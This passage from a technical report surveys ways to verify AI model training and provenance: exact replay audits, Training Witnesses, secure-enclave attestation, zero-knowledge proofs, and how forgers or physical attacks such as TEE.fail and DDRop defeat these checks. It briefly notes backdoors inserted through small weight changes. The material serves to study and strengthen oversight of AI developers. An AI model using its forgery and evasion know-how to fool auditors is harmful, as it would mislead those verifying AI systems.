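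Secretly added data is a much bigger problem, since the verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about and can only look for side effects. In the GPT-2 experiments, adding 5% of computer code to one segment of web text made the weights move suspiciously far. But that 5% was about 25 million tokens, or roughly 190 novels of 130,000 tokens each. A single novel would be far too small to notice. Choi and colleagues say their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations.

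They also describe their strategies as "not provably robust". They tested the strategies against known kinds of forgery and invited others to find new ones. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts become training data, because nobody can hash that data in advance. This is a serious gap now that developers use it so much. The verifier also has to see the developer's data, weights and code, so the developer has to trust the verifier to keep them secret.

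### Why honest replays differ

Rounding complicates the obvious way to compare a replay with the record, which is to compare hashes, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result and therefore the hash. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

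GPUs keep more digits, but rounding still makes their sums depend on the order of addition. Thousands of threads share one large sum, and different types of GPU divide it differently. Delays in fetching numbers from memory can also change the order. Each training step starts from the slightly different weights the previous step produced, so the differences grow.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software, the same random seed and deterministic settings. Each type of GPU could repeat its own result exactly, but the three types produced three different models. For an image classifier, accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7% across the three types.

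A one-bit rounding difference changes a hash completely, so comparing hashes can't distinguish a rounding difference from a forgery. Proof-of-learning therefore accepts near matches, but a forger can exploit that tolerance. Removing it requires honest re-runs to match the original run to the last bit.

Srivastava and colleagues do this with recorded rounding. The trainer and the auditor both compute with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. The hardware differences are mostly in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them. Occasionally the two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 do when rounding to whole numbers. The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded up or down whenever a value came close to a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

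With this method, full training of a 23-million-parameter image classifier and fine-tuning of GPT-2 each produced identical weights on every pair of GPU types tested. A verifier can therefore compare hashes without allowing for small numerical differences, which a forger could otherwise exploit.

### Finding the first disagreement

The scheme is called optimistic because the client accepts the model unless somebody challenges it. A challenge proceeds as follows:

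1. The auditor gets the data, code, random seed and rounding log, and repeats the whole run.
2. Both parties hash their weights at the same checkpoints and build a hash tree from the hashes.
3. If the roots match, the trainer did the training as specified.
4. If they differ, the parties compare the branches below, follow the one where the first difference lies, and repeat until they reach a single checkpoint.
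5. They now have two neighbouring checkpoints such that the hashes match at the first and differ at the second. A judge re-runs only the stretch between them to see who is right.

For a million checkpoints, the search takes about 20 rounds. The judge needs very little computing power, and will catch a false accusation because the auditor has to name the exact place where the trainer allegedly went wrong.

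The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding logs are a bigger obstacle. For GPT-2 they took up about 20 MB per step after compression. That is less than a hundredth of the space needed to save the weights at every step, but one pass through a Shakespeare corpus of 1.1 million tokens would still produce about 40 GB. If the logs grew in proportion to the data, training even a model as small as GPT-2 on a trillion tokens would produce close to 40 petabytes. Nearly all of this is wasted, since the auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which corrections the auditor will need.

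The scheme also needs at least one honest auditor who is willing to repeat the run and has enough computing power to do so. A trainer with a secret model has to show the auditor the model's weights.

Exact replay may be easier under controlled conditions. Xia and colleagues used deterministic computation to replay 2,100 steps of fine-tuning bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. However, they trained only a small set of added weights. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme for checking training, still allows for small differences between honest parties' devices.

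### Training Witnesses

Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) does most of the checking during the training run. A small attesting program runs beside the training code on the developer's machines. It signs a record of every step and replays a random sample of steps while the data and weights are still in memory. Outsiders then check the signed records without re-running any training or seeing how the developer trained the model.

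Before the run, the developer declares its update rule. The system compiles the rule into a closed program and records its hash and size. The size matters because a developer could otherwise hide training data inside the code. For each step, the attesting program then does the following:

1. It records a short sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state and hashes of the batch.
2. After the update, it records the new sketch and the new state.
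3. It computes a pseudorandom number from everything recorded so far, together with secret material. If the number falls in the lowest 1% of its range, the program challenges the step.
4. For a challenged step, it re-runs the declared update from the same inputs. It compares the sketch, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one.

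The developer commits to the result of each step before it can know whether the program will check that step, so it can't be honest only on the steps that get checked. It also can't keep restarting until it gets a favorable selection of steps to check, because the verifier gives each run a one-time number and an abandoned run counts as a failure.

### The signed chain and the sketches

Each record contains the hash of the one before, as in the signed lineages described earlier. At every step, the program also derives a new signing key from the current one with a one-way function, publishes the new public key inside the signed record, and discards the old private key. Someone who stole the current key could not use it to rewrite earlier records.

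Hashing or saving billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program records a sketch. It multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q with far fewer columns,

r = θQ,

and hashes the result. Liu and Sharma prove that if a change to a row of θ leaves r untouched, it must alter more numbers in that row than Q has columns. Suppose a row has 4,096 numbers and the sketch keeps 1% as many, or 41. A change that the sketch misses then has to alter at least 42 numbers in the row. The idea is that a cheat either shows up in the sketch or is spread over enough weights to give the random comparison in step 4 a better chance of finding it.

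The sketches also link the chain to the released model. A user who has the weights can compute their sketch and look for it in the record, so the developer can't attach a clean record to a different model. Liu and Sharma tried to optimize a 100-million-parameter model against the sketch so that the model would behave differently without detection. The sketch detected every attempt shown in their plots.

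### Asking what was in the data

The program makes two kinds of hash for each batch. One is an ordinary cryptographic hash of the whole batch. The other is a series of rolling hashes, one for every run of L consecutive tokens x₁, …, x_L:

h = x₁a^(L−1) + x₂a^(L−2) + … + x_L (mod p),

where a is a fixed number and p a large prime. When the window moves along by one token, the program updates the sum without starting again, so it can cover every window cheaply.

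An outsider can look up a passage of L tokens by hashing it and searching the chain for the hash. A match means the passage was almost certainly in the training data (an inclusion query). If no step contains a match, the passage was not in the recorded data in that form (an exclusion query). Someone with a copy of dataset X could check D's claim by searching the chain for every L-token window in X.

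Liu and Sharma's public leaderboard speeds up the search with a Bloom filter, a compact table that can wrongly report a match but never misses a real one. A "not found" result is therefore more reliable than a match, which is useful for checking claims of exclusion.

Like the proofs of absence for signed datasets, the query covers only exact text, so it would miss a paraphrase of X. A common phrase can also match even if it didn't come from X. The chain covers only the recorded run, so if D started from an existing model, it would not show whether that model had already learned from X. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier can inspect the starting weights and would notice undeclared information there. This is unrealistic for a pretrained model, for the same reasons that training data is hard to find in a finished model. It is safer to require a starting model to have its own proof, as Jia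 and colleagues do.

### Tests and the main assumption

Liu and Sharma tested Training Witnesses on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 1% of steps checked, training on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The record didn't change the training, and a small test run gave identical results with and without it. An outsider can check the chain in one pass on a single processor core.

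Researchers tested the system by inserting, removing or swapping sequences in the data at various rates. It detected these changes almost every time at rates that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. Frontier developers train much larger models on thousands of GPUs, where the system's overhead could be different.

All of this depends on Liu and Sharma's stated assumption that the developer can't forge the attesting program's behaviour, copy out its code or modify it without breaking the chain. This is a lot to assume, because the developer controls the machine the program runs on. To protect the program, Liu and Sharma use white-box cryptography, which tries to hide keys inside software even from someone who can inspect the software as it runs.

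The technique has a poor history. In 2004, Olivier Billet and colleagues broke the best-known early design, a version of the AES cipher. That doesn't mean Liu and Sharma's program is broken, but they have done little to test it. They gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a false record. The agent worked for eight hours and failed. They describe this test as a minimal exercise, not a full security audit.

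A developer with a lot at stake could spend far more than eight hours. The protection may be good enough for an academic leaderboard, but for a regulator or a court, I would want the program to run on hardware the developer can't tamper with, or to come with a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. Liu and Sharma's formal proofs assume a cryptographic proof of this kind.

### How much a 1% check catches

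Let q be the chance that the checker replays any given step, and let k be the number of false steps. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − q. If the draws are independent and a replay always exposes a false step, all k escape with probability (1 − q)^k, so

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

| False steps (k) | 1% of steps checked | 10% of steps checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
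| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.997% |
| 500 | 99.3% | nearly 100% |

The chance of catching a cheat depends on the number of false steps and the share of steps re-run, regardless of the run's length. If 500 steps in a million-step run are false, they make up only 0.05% of it, but re-running a random 1% of steps (q = 1%) still catches at least one of them 99.3% of the time. At the same q, the chance of catching a cheat reaches 95% when 299 steps are false.

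A verifier who can replay only k segments of a training run, chosen at random, can calculate the chance of hitting at least one fabricated segment. Nguyen and colleagues give this chance as 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the share of the run that was fabricated. If that share is a tenth, replaying 29 segments gives a 95% chance. They tested this only on tiny models, with up to 500,000 parameters.

Both versions assume that the trainer can't predict the sample. In *ReplayAudit*, the trainer seals its records before a public source of randomness publishes the value that determines the sample. Checking only the largest updates, as proof-of-learning does, removes this protection.

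Xia and colleagues tested audits that aimed some checks at steps with unusual losses or update sizes and spread the rest at random. Compared with purely random checks, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the cheat was a changed learning rate. But when the cheat was skipping updates, the targeted checks could miss the false steps altogether, and the audit then took 38% longer. Xia and colleagues also knew where the cheats were when they set the budgets for these checks, which a real auditor would not know.

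Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that no statistical detector they tried could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that reused genuine training statistics. They could expose the fabricated runs only by re-running the computation.

### One false step

By this formula, a 1% check misses a single false step 99 times in 100. Replaying later steps doesn't reveal it either. Xia and colleagues explain that a trainer can compute every later step correctly from weights that it has already altered, and each of those steps will pass its replay. The effect of one false step can therefore last to the end of the run without creating more false steps for a check to find.

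Some other check therefore has to cover every step. In Training Witnesses, the sketches and the attesting program partly do this. They tie the output of each step to the input of the next, so the developer can't swap the weights between steps. But the program can check whether the update within a step followed the declared rule only by challenging that step.

Liu and Sharma prove that a single false step will be caught with some minimum probability, but that minimum is even lower than 1%. In the worst case, the sketch misses the change, and the program catches it only if it challenges the step and then happens to compare one of the altered weights. With 42 altered weights out of 2 billion, the chance is about one in five billion. Their experiments are more reassuring, because detection rates for false data matched the simple formula and the weight changes that the sketch missed had almost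 no effect on the model's output.

A genuine training step moves the weights only slightly, so limiting the size of each update would restrict how much a single false step could achieve, and it would add little overhead. But Choi and colleagues warn that even small changes to the weights might be enough to insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Full coverage requires either a secure enclave that runs every step or a zero-knowledge proof of every step, both of which later sections discuss.

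### What a perfect replay leaves open

If D records a run and an auditor replays every step with bit-for-bit identical results, the auditor knows that the recorded starting weights, data and code lead to the finished weights.

The auditor doesn't know whether D carried out other runs. D may have trained a second model on dataset X without switching on the recorder, and the chain for the first model would look the same. If D then serves the second model to customers, the record is genuine but describes a different model from the one they use. An unrecorded run can also influence the recorded one. D might use a model trained on X to write some of the declared training data, or might run secret experiments to find the best settings. Nguyen and colleagues say explicitly that their system checks whether a run followed its plan, not how the scientist arrived at the plan.

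Ruling out other runs would take evidence about D's computers, such as a full account of what each of them did during the period. A record of one run can't provide that, however detailed.

Replay also depends on when D made the record. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, combines a hash chain with exact replay of the model's interactions with its environment. It concludes that this method can show that nobody altered the stored record and that the environment can reproduce it, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it. Dated commitments during the run, described earlier, reduce this problem.

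Like a signature, replay can't expose a wrong label. If D declares a file of pirated novels as "licensed news articles", every step will still replay perfectly. Xia and colleagues leave harmful data out of scope for a similar reason, since there is no false step to find if the trainer declared the data and used it as declared. An exclusion query would help a novelist whose book is in the file, because she can search for her own sentences. Somebody still has to trace the rest of the file to its source.

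## What do secure enclaves attest, and where have they failed?

Training Witnesses depends on a program running without tampering on a machine owned by the developer it is checking. Chip makers sell secure enclaves for roughly this purpose. An enclave is hardware that isolates a program even from the computer's operating system and administrators. If D trains a model entirely inside an enclave, the protection covers every step, whereas a replay covers only a sample of them.

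Most server enclaves now protect a whole virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program.

### From start-up to a signed report

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe how remote attestation works on Intel's chips. If D wants to show an auditor that it trained a model with program P, the process goes roughly like this:

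1. D's server creates an enclave and loads a disk image containing P. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the rest of the server never gets.
2. Before the image starts, a trusted Intel module hashes it to get the measurement. Separate registers record what the enclave loads later.
3. The auditor sends a nonce. P puts it into a 64-byte field that programs can fill as they like, along with hashes of the training data and the finished weights.
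4. The processor combines the measurement, the module's version and P's 64 bytes into a report. It adds a check value that only this processor can compute.
5. A small Intel enclave on the same machine confirms the check value and signs the report with an attestation key.
6. The auditor follows the certificates back to Intel. A key specific to this chip vouches for the attestation key, and Intel vouches for the chip's key.

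Sixty-four bytes can hold only two SHA-256 hashes, so a program with more to report can hash the whole list and include that hash.

In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan describes the result of attestation as a "certificate showing that something came from software with a certain hash". The auditor still has to find out what that software does, usually by reading the source code, building the image from it and checking that the hash matches. Rezabek and colleagues point out that cloud providers sometimes put their own software layer inside the protected area, and that Microsoft's was once closed-source, so customers couldn't check it this way.

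If P is an honest training program, the report shows that data with a given hash produced weights with a given hash. The auditor doesn't have to see the data or repeat the training. But like a perfect replay, the report can't rule out that D mislabelled the data or carried out other runs outside the enclave.

### Adding GPUs

Intel's enclave covers the main processor, but large models train on GPUs. NVIDIA's H100 and newer Blackwell chips have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU. The GPU starts up in a protected state and signs a report on its firmware and settings, using a key that NVIDIA has certified. Software in the CPU enclave checks this report and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU. If there are several GPUs, they also encrypt the traffic between them.

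The auditor therefore receives one report backed by Intel and another backed by NVIDIA, and has to know that both describe the same computer. The software in the CPU enclave provides that assurance, because it made the connection to the GPU. If the Intel report is forged, a genuine NVIDIA report doesn't show which GPU did the work, or whether any protected GPU did.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this protection slows things down. They ran the same workloads with and without it on a server with eight B200 GPUs:

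| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, one GPU | under 1% |
| Answering requests, four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Answering requests, eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training, eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Reaching the first three figures requires careful configuration. With standard serving software, the slowdown could reach 30–40%. The GPUs calculate as fast as before, but communication takes longer. Submitting a task from the CPU to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a simulation of text generation with about 181 tasks per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the tasks into a single submission cut the slowdown to 4%.

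Bundling doesn't help with encrypted traffic between GPUs, which accounts for the whole training slowdown. The tests also used only one server, so they don't cover the traffic between servers that a frontier training run would need. Both authors work for a confidential-computing company, though they note that NVIDIA has independently reported a similarly low overhead for answering requests. They assumed the hardware was secure.

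### Binding weights to code and data

Mithril Security's *AICert* was an early attempt to use such hardware for provenance. It relied mainly on trusted platform modules (TPMs), security chips that record hashes of the software a computer loads. A model developer ran its training code and data on a prepared machine, and AICert then issued a certificate that tied the hash of the weights to the hashes of the code and data.

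Mithril Security advertised this as a way to prove that a model had not trained on copyrighted data, but the certificate only identifies the training files, and somebody still has to check them for copyrighted material. A TPM also doesn't shield a running program from the machine's administrator, which an enclave is meant to do. The company still describes AICert as under development and invites people to sign up for a beta.

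Laminator, which Vasisht Duddu and colleagues published in 2025, splits the certificate into parts. Developers already publish "model cards" that list a model's training data and test scores, but readers have to take the developer's word for them. Laminator runs each operation inside an enclave and produces a signed entry for a "property card". There are four kinds of entry:

- the distribution of some attribute in a dataset, such as the share of women
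- the dataset and settings that produced a model
- a model's score on a test set
- the model that gave a particular answer

Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on Intel SGX with small networks for tables, images and text. Asokan, a co-author, reports that measuring and signing added at most 2.05% to the time for dataset statistics, 0.32% for training and 0.35% for evaluation. But Laminator runs only on CPUs, which makes it impractical for large language models. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX.

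### PAL\*M and large language models

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends Laminator's approach to language models, using Intel TDX and an H100 GPU. It has to handle datasets too large for the enclave's memory, which stay on an ordinary disk that D controls. D could let the enclave hash an innocent version of the data and then swap in another before training starts.

PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the training program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. PAL\*M multiplies the hashes of the records instead:

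MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(d_n ‖ n) (mod q),

where d_i is record i, ‖ means joining end to end, h turns its input into a large number and q is a 2,048-bit prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product, so any shuffle of the same records gives the same value. Each record's position number goes into its hash, so D can't hand over record 7 when the program asks for record 3 without changing the result.

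The table gives running times inside the enclave with and without PAL\*M. Where an operation used a dataset, it stayed on disk.

| Operation | Model | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset statistics | none | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
| Training | GPT-2 (124M parameters) | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1% |
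| Quantization | Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5% |
| MMLU benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Session of 50 prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| Single prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues give lower percentages, such as 66% for single prompts, because they divide the extra time by the new total instead of the original time. They also tested Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, with broadly similar results. None of these figures includes the enclave's own overhead.

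Overhead is high for a single prompt because PAL\*M spends about 27 seconds hashing, nearly all of it on the model's 15 GB of weights. A session of 50 prompts needs only about a second more. When the whole dataset fits in the enclave's memory, one ordinary hash is enough, and the extra time for training GPT-2 drops to about 0.01%.

An auditor can connect an answer to the training data by matching the weights hash at the end of a training record with the one at the start of an answer record. If the hardware is sound, this also closes the gap in Sharif's chain of signatures, because a provider can't produce a valid record for an answer relayed from another company's model.

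PAL\*M can't handle a run spread over many machines, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave support for this to future work. The auditor also needs a trusted source to identify which dataset a hash belongs to.

### Changes while the program runs

An enclave's measurement describes its software at start-up. If an attacker later exploits a bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the measurement stays the same. The attacker could replace the weights after PAL\*M has hashed them, or send a request to a smaller model in the same enclave.

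EVOLVE addresses this problem. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, describe a small monitor that runs inside the enclave alongside the models. Before deployment, a modified compiler rewrites the program so that almost every write to memory passes through the monitor, as does every jump whose destination the program chooses while running. The monitor keeps four flags:

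- the requested operation started
- it finished
- nothing made a forbidden write, such as another model overwriting the answer
- nothing made a forbidden jump

The signed report includes these flags along with the input and output, and a verifier accepts the report only if all four flags are set to 1.

The prototype uses Intel TDX without a GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested it on decision-tree models and small neural networks trained on five public datasets. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for the tree models and 2.13 times as long for the networks. The worst case was 3.73 times as long, but the added time never exceeded two milliseconds. EVOLVE doesn't yet work with large language models. Its monitor can't track what a GPU writes to its own memory, and NVIDIA's drivers need a full operating system, which the prototype lacks.

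The Weight Custody Manifest of September 2026 controls where a model's weights may be used but does not establish where they came from, so a developer could presumably write one for weights that it had copied from a rival. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence, so it did not show how well the manifest would work with reports from real hardware.

### Attacks on the hardware

PAL\*M and EVOLVE assume that nobody physically tampers with the machine. In October 2025, two groups of researchers showed that such tampering is cheap.

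The first attack, Battering RAM, uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed it, and KU Leuven puts its cost at under 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack works against Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The device passes the start-up checks and later lets an attacker corrupt the enclave's encrypted memory or restore old contents, so the memory is no longer private or protected from changes.

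The TEE.fail attack affects servers with the newer DDR5 memory. In *Poster: TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe carrying it out for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. They also recovered signing keys from software running inside an enclave on AMD's latest server chips.

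They also presented a GPU report from one computer as if it came from another, which let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while a language-model application ran without protection. The forged Intel report made the connection between CPU and GPU look genuine, so they didn't need to break the GPU.

A third physical attack followed in September 2026. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a small, low-cost board that someone can install in minutes. It exploits the fact that these enclaves check that memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so a server can keep using old data without detecting it. The researchers used the board to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the attacker also needs control of the server, which a developer has over its own machines.

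Intel and AMD don't regard such attacks as failures of their products. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps to the company's earlier position that they are out of scope. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, a software update can't fix the memory encryption in existing chips. They trace the weakness to Intel's choice of weaker encryption for its server enclaves, which allowed them to protect up to a terabyte of memory. Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB.

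The vendors' position makes sense for the customers they had in mind. A bank that rents a cloud server worries about hackers and other tenants, and relies on the cloud company to guard the building. But a developer that trains on its own servers controls the building, and may be the party the auditor suspects.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the provenance systems PAL\*M and EVOLVE on a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor, the same generation that Chuang and colleagues attacked. The Blackwell tests used a Xeon 6, which is also on Intel's list of affected products.

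### Attacks through software alone

Some recent attacks on AMD's enclaves don't require physical access to the machine. *Mior* (2026) describes one in which whoever controls the server's software can read and change an enclave's memory, or forge valid attestation reports.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another attack, against AMD's first generation of chips with SEV-SNP. Each chip derives a new signing key from a root secret when its firmware changes, so that outdated firmware can't pass as current. The attack extracts that root secret through software. Vendors can often patch a software flaw, but a secret that has already leaked stays exposed.

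### Why one leaked key affects other machines

An auditor who checks a report over the internet sees only data and a signature. If the auditor accepts reports from any genuine Intel chip, a key taken from one server is enough to sign a report about a training run that never happened. Chuang and colleagues say they can use their leaked key to sign forged reports on any CPU.

Leaked keys weaken an honest developer's reports even if nobody has tampered with its server, because the auditor can't distinguish those reports from forgeries. Suppose honest developers always produce a valid report, and only one dishonest developer in 10,000 can forge one. A valid report then multiplies the odds that a developer is honest by 10,000. If leaked keys allow one dishonest developer in five to forge a report, a valid report multiplies those odds by only 5.

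A forger also doesn't have to carry out the attack personally, since a key is a short string that people can copy or sell. The forger can backdate reports, so the leak casts doubt on old ones that nobody had logged independently before it. *πCreds* (2026), a proposal for enclave-signed credentials by Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, states that extracting an attestation key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". It adds that a credential issued by a compromised enclave stays valid, however brief the compromise was.

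The forger can't easily hide which chip the key came from. Intel's certificate ties the key to that chip's unique identifier, so every report signed with the key can be traced to that chip. The main proposals for repairing attestation use this traceability or try to establish where the machine is.

### Proving where the machine is

Ordinary attestation shows what software is running but not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that this lets an attacker divert a supposedly attested connection to a compromised machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues, who found the problem, tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The attack affects real systems, including the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

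Rezabek and colleagues add evidence of where the enclave is running. They combine the enclave's report with a signed record from a TPM that a cloud provider has certified as its own. The report and the record cover some of the same start-up measurements, so a verifier can compare them. But a dishonest operator could run the enclave on its own machine and take the TPM record from an honest machine in the cloud. To counter this for customers who rent a whole physical server, the enclave includes a hash of the TPM's key in its report, and the TPM releases that key only if the server started with the expected software.

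This works only if the cloud provider doesn't tamper with its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues argue that the provider won't, because it would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain from an attack.

The argument is reasonable if D rents its servers from an unrelated cloud company. D's staff can't physically reach the memory, and the cloud company has little reason to help D lie about its training data. The auditor still has to require the proof of location, because otherwise D could rent a server for show and present a report signed with a leaked key.

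The argument fails if D owns the data centre, because D would then be certifying its own honesty. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and also runs the cloud where Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype. A certificate from Google could reassure an outside customer, but it would do little to settle a dispute over Gemini's training data. A cloud company that has invested in D has a milder form of the same problem.

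The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Members can witness a machine in person and attach tamper-evident beacons, and a majority must approve each new entry. This is more promising for a developer with its own data centre, because outsiders check the machines. But a single visit is not enough, because someone can install a device like DDRop's in minutes. The machines need seals or guards for as long as anyone relies on their reports.

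### Endorsing particular chips

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes a simpler scheme, in which an organisation reads the unique identifier of each chip it manages and signs a certificate containing it. A verifier first checks the enclave's report in the usual way, then confirms that the chip's identifier is one the organisation has signed. A report signed with a key stolen from a chip the organisation has not certified fails this second check. The extra check takes about five milliseconds and works with both Intel's and AMD's enclaves. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD offers one aimed at cloud providers.

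Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can access the organisation's own machines. If D signs certificates for its own servers, the scheme stops outsiders from passing off their machines as D's, but it doesn't stop D from attacking a server it has endorsed and stealing the key. The stolen key would carry an approved identifier, and a report forged with it would pass both checks.

An independent inspector could sign the certificates instead, but would have to control physical access to the servers. Even then, the inspector could endorse a chip whose key D had extracted before the inspector arrived. Sakurai suggests resetting a machine's attestation data when an organisation puts it into service, which Intel's SGX platform allows, but here the inspector would have to do the reset rather than D.

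### Revoking leaked keys

Once someone discovers a leak, Intel or AMD can revoke the affected chip's certificate, and verifiers who check the revocation list will reject that chip's reports. Telling the manufacturer and waiting for it to act can take time, so Sakurai's scheme lets an organisation withdraw its own endorsement immediately.

Revocation works best when an honest owner discovers a theft and reports it, but a developer that extracts a key from its own server has no reason to tell anyone. The attack may leave no sign in the attestation reports, and the machines in the TEE.fail experiments had the highest trust rating. An auditor could still find out, for example if two attestation reports placed the same chip in different data centres or an employee came forward.

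Revocation also affects genuine records from before the theft, as with the revoked keys in Sharif's draft. Independent dates for the reports help only if the auditor can also tell when the theft happened.

Even on D's own hardware, an enclave's report is somewhat better evidence than D's signature. D can lie in a signed notice by typing a false sentence, but forging a report requires a leaked key or an attack on one of its servers, and an employee who knows about the forgery could disclose it. That may deter a company from hiding a minor licensing problem, but a $1,000 attack device is a small expense when a lawsuit or a frontier model is at stake.

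## Can zero-knowledge proofs show which model answered or how it was trained?

A zero-knowledge proof proves that a computation was correct while revealing nothing else about its private inputs, and anyone can check it on an ordinary computer. Unlike an enclave's report, it doesn't depend on a signing chip or on who had physical access to the server.

The kind that matters most here is the zkSNARK, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". Suppose D runs a secret model over the internet and wants to prove that it gave answer y to prompt x. D first publishes a commitment C to the weights. It then proves this statement:

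there are weights w that match C, and the model with weights w turns x into y.

C, x and y are public, and w stays secret. D sends a short proof, and the user runs a checking program on C, x, y and the proof. Such a system needs three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and D follows the procedure, the check passes.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, D can't feasibly make a proof that passes, except with negligible probability.
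- Zero knowledge: the proof tells the user nothing about w except that the statement is true.

"Succinct" means the proof is short and checking it takes far less work than running the model. "Non-interactive" means D can send it in one message. Without the commitment, the proof would show almost nothing about which model answered, because for almost any answer there is some set of weights that produces it.

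### How a short check covers a long computation

It may seem impossible to check a computation without repeating it, but Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to do it for matrix multiplication in 1977, and matrix multiplication is most of what a language model does. Suppose D claims that A times B equals M. The user draws a random vector r and checks whether

A(Br) = Mr.

If M is correct, this always holds. If any entry of M is wrong, and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p, it holds with probability at most 1/p. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, computing the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

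D must fix M before learning r, or it could construct a wrong M that passes for that particular r. In a zkSNARK, D first commits to its intermediate results, then computes r by hashing the commitment. If D changes a result, r changes too. Other techniques let the user run checks like this on the committed values without seeing them.

Functions that aren't sums and products need another method, such as a public table of allowed input-output pairs. D then proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

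Zero-knowledge proofs use exact arithmetic, whereas GPUs round as they calculate. Developers of proof systems have therefore usually converted the model to whole numbers first, so the proof is about a slightly different model from the one that GPUs normally run.

### Mathematics instead of a chip maker

noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* draws the contrast with enclaves neatly: hardware attestation proves that a computation happened inside a measured environment, instead of proving the computation mathematically. The difference is largest when the party under suspicion owns the server. A zkSNARK has no attestation key to steal, and opening up the machine doesn't help anyone forge a proof.

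Enclaves still add much less overhead than zero-knowledge proofs. With careful configuration, they slow a model's answers by a few percent, while SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, puts the overhead of making a zkSNARK at roughly five to six orders of magnitude. An enclave can also hide the customer's prompt from the company that runs the server. A proof of this kind hides the provider's weights from the customer, but the provider still sees the prompt.

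Proof systems also rely on different mathematical assumptions. The smallest proofs take 192 bytes, according to SIGARCH, but they typically rely on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Many also need a trusted setup, in which somebody uses secret numbers to generate public parameters and then destroys the secret numbers. Anyone who kept the secret numbers could forge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), which adapts a DeepSeek model, avoids the trusted setup. Proofs built from hash functions can avoid both the setup and the vulnerability to quantum computers, but they take up megabytes.

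### FlashProve

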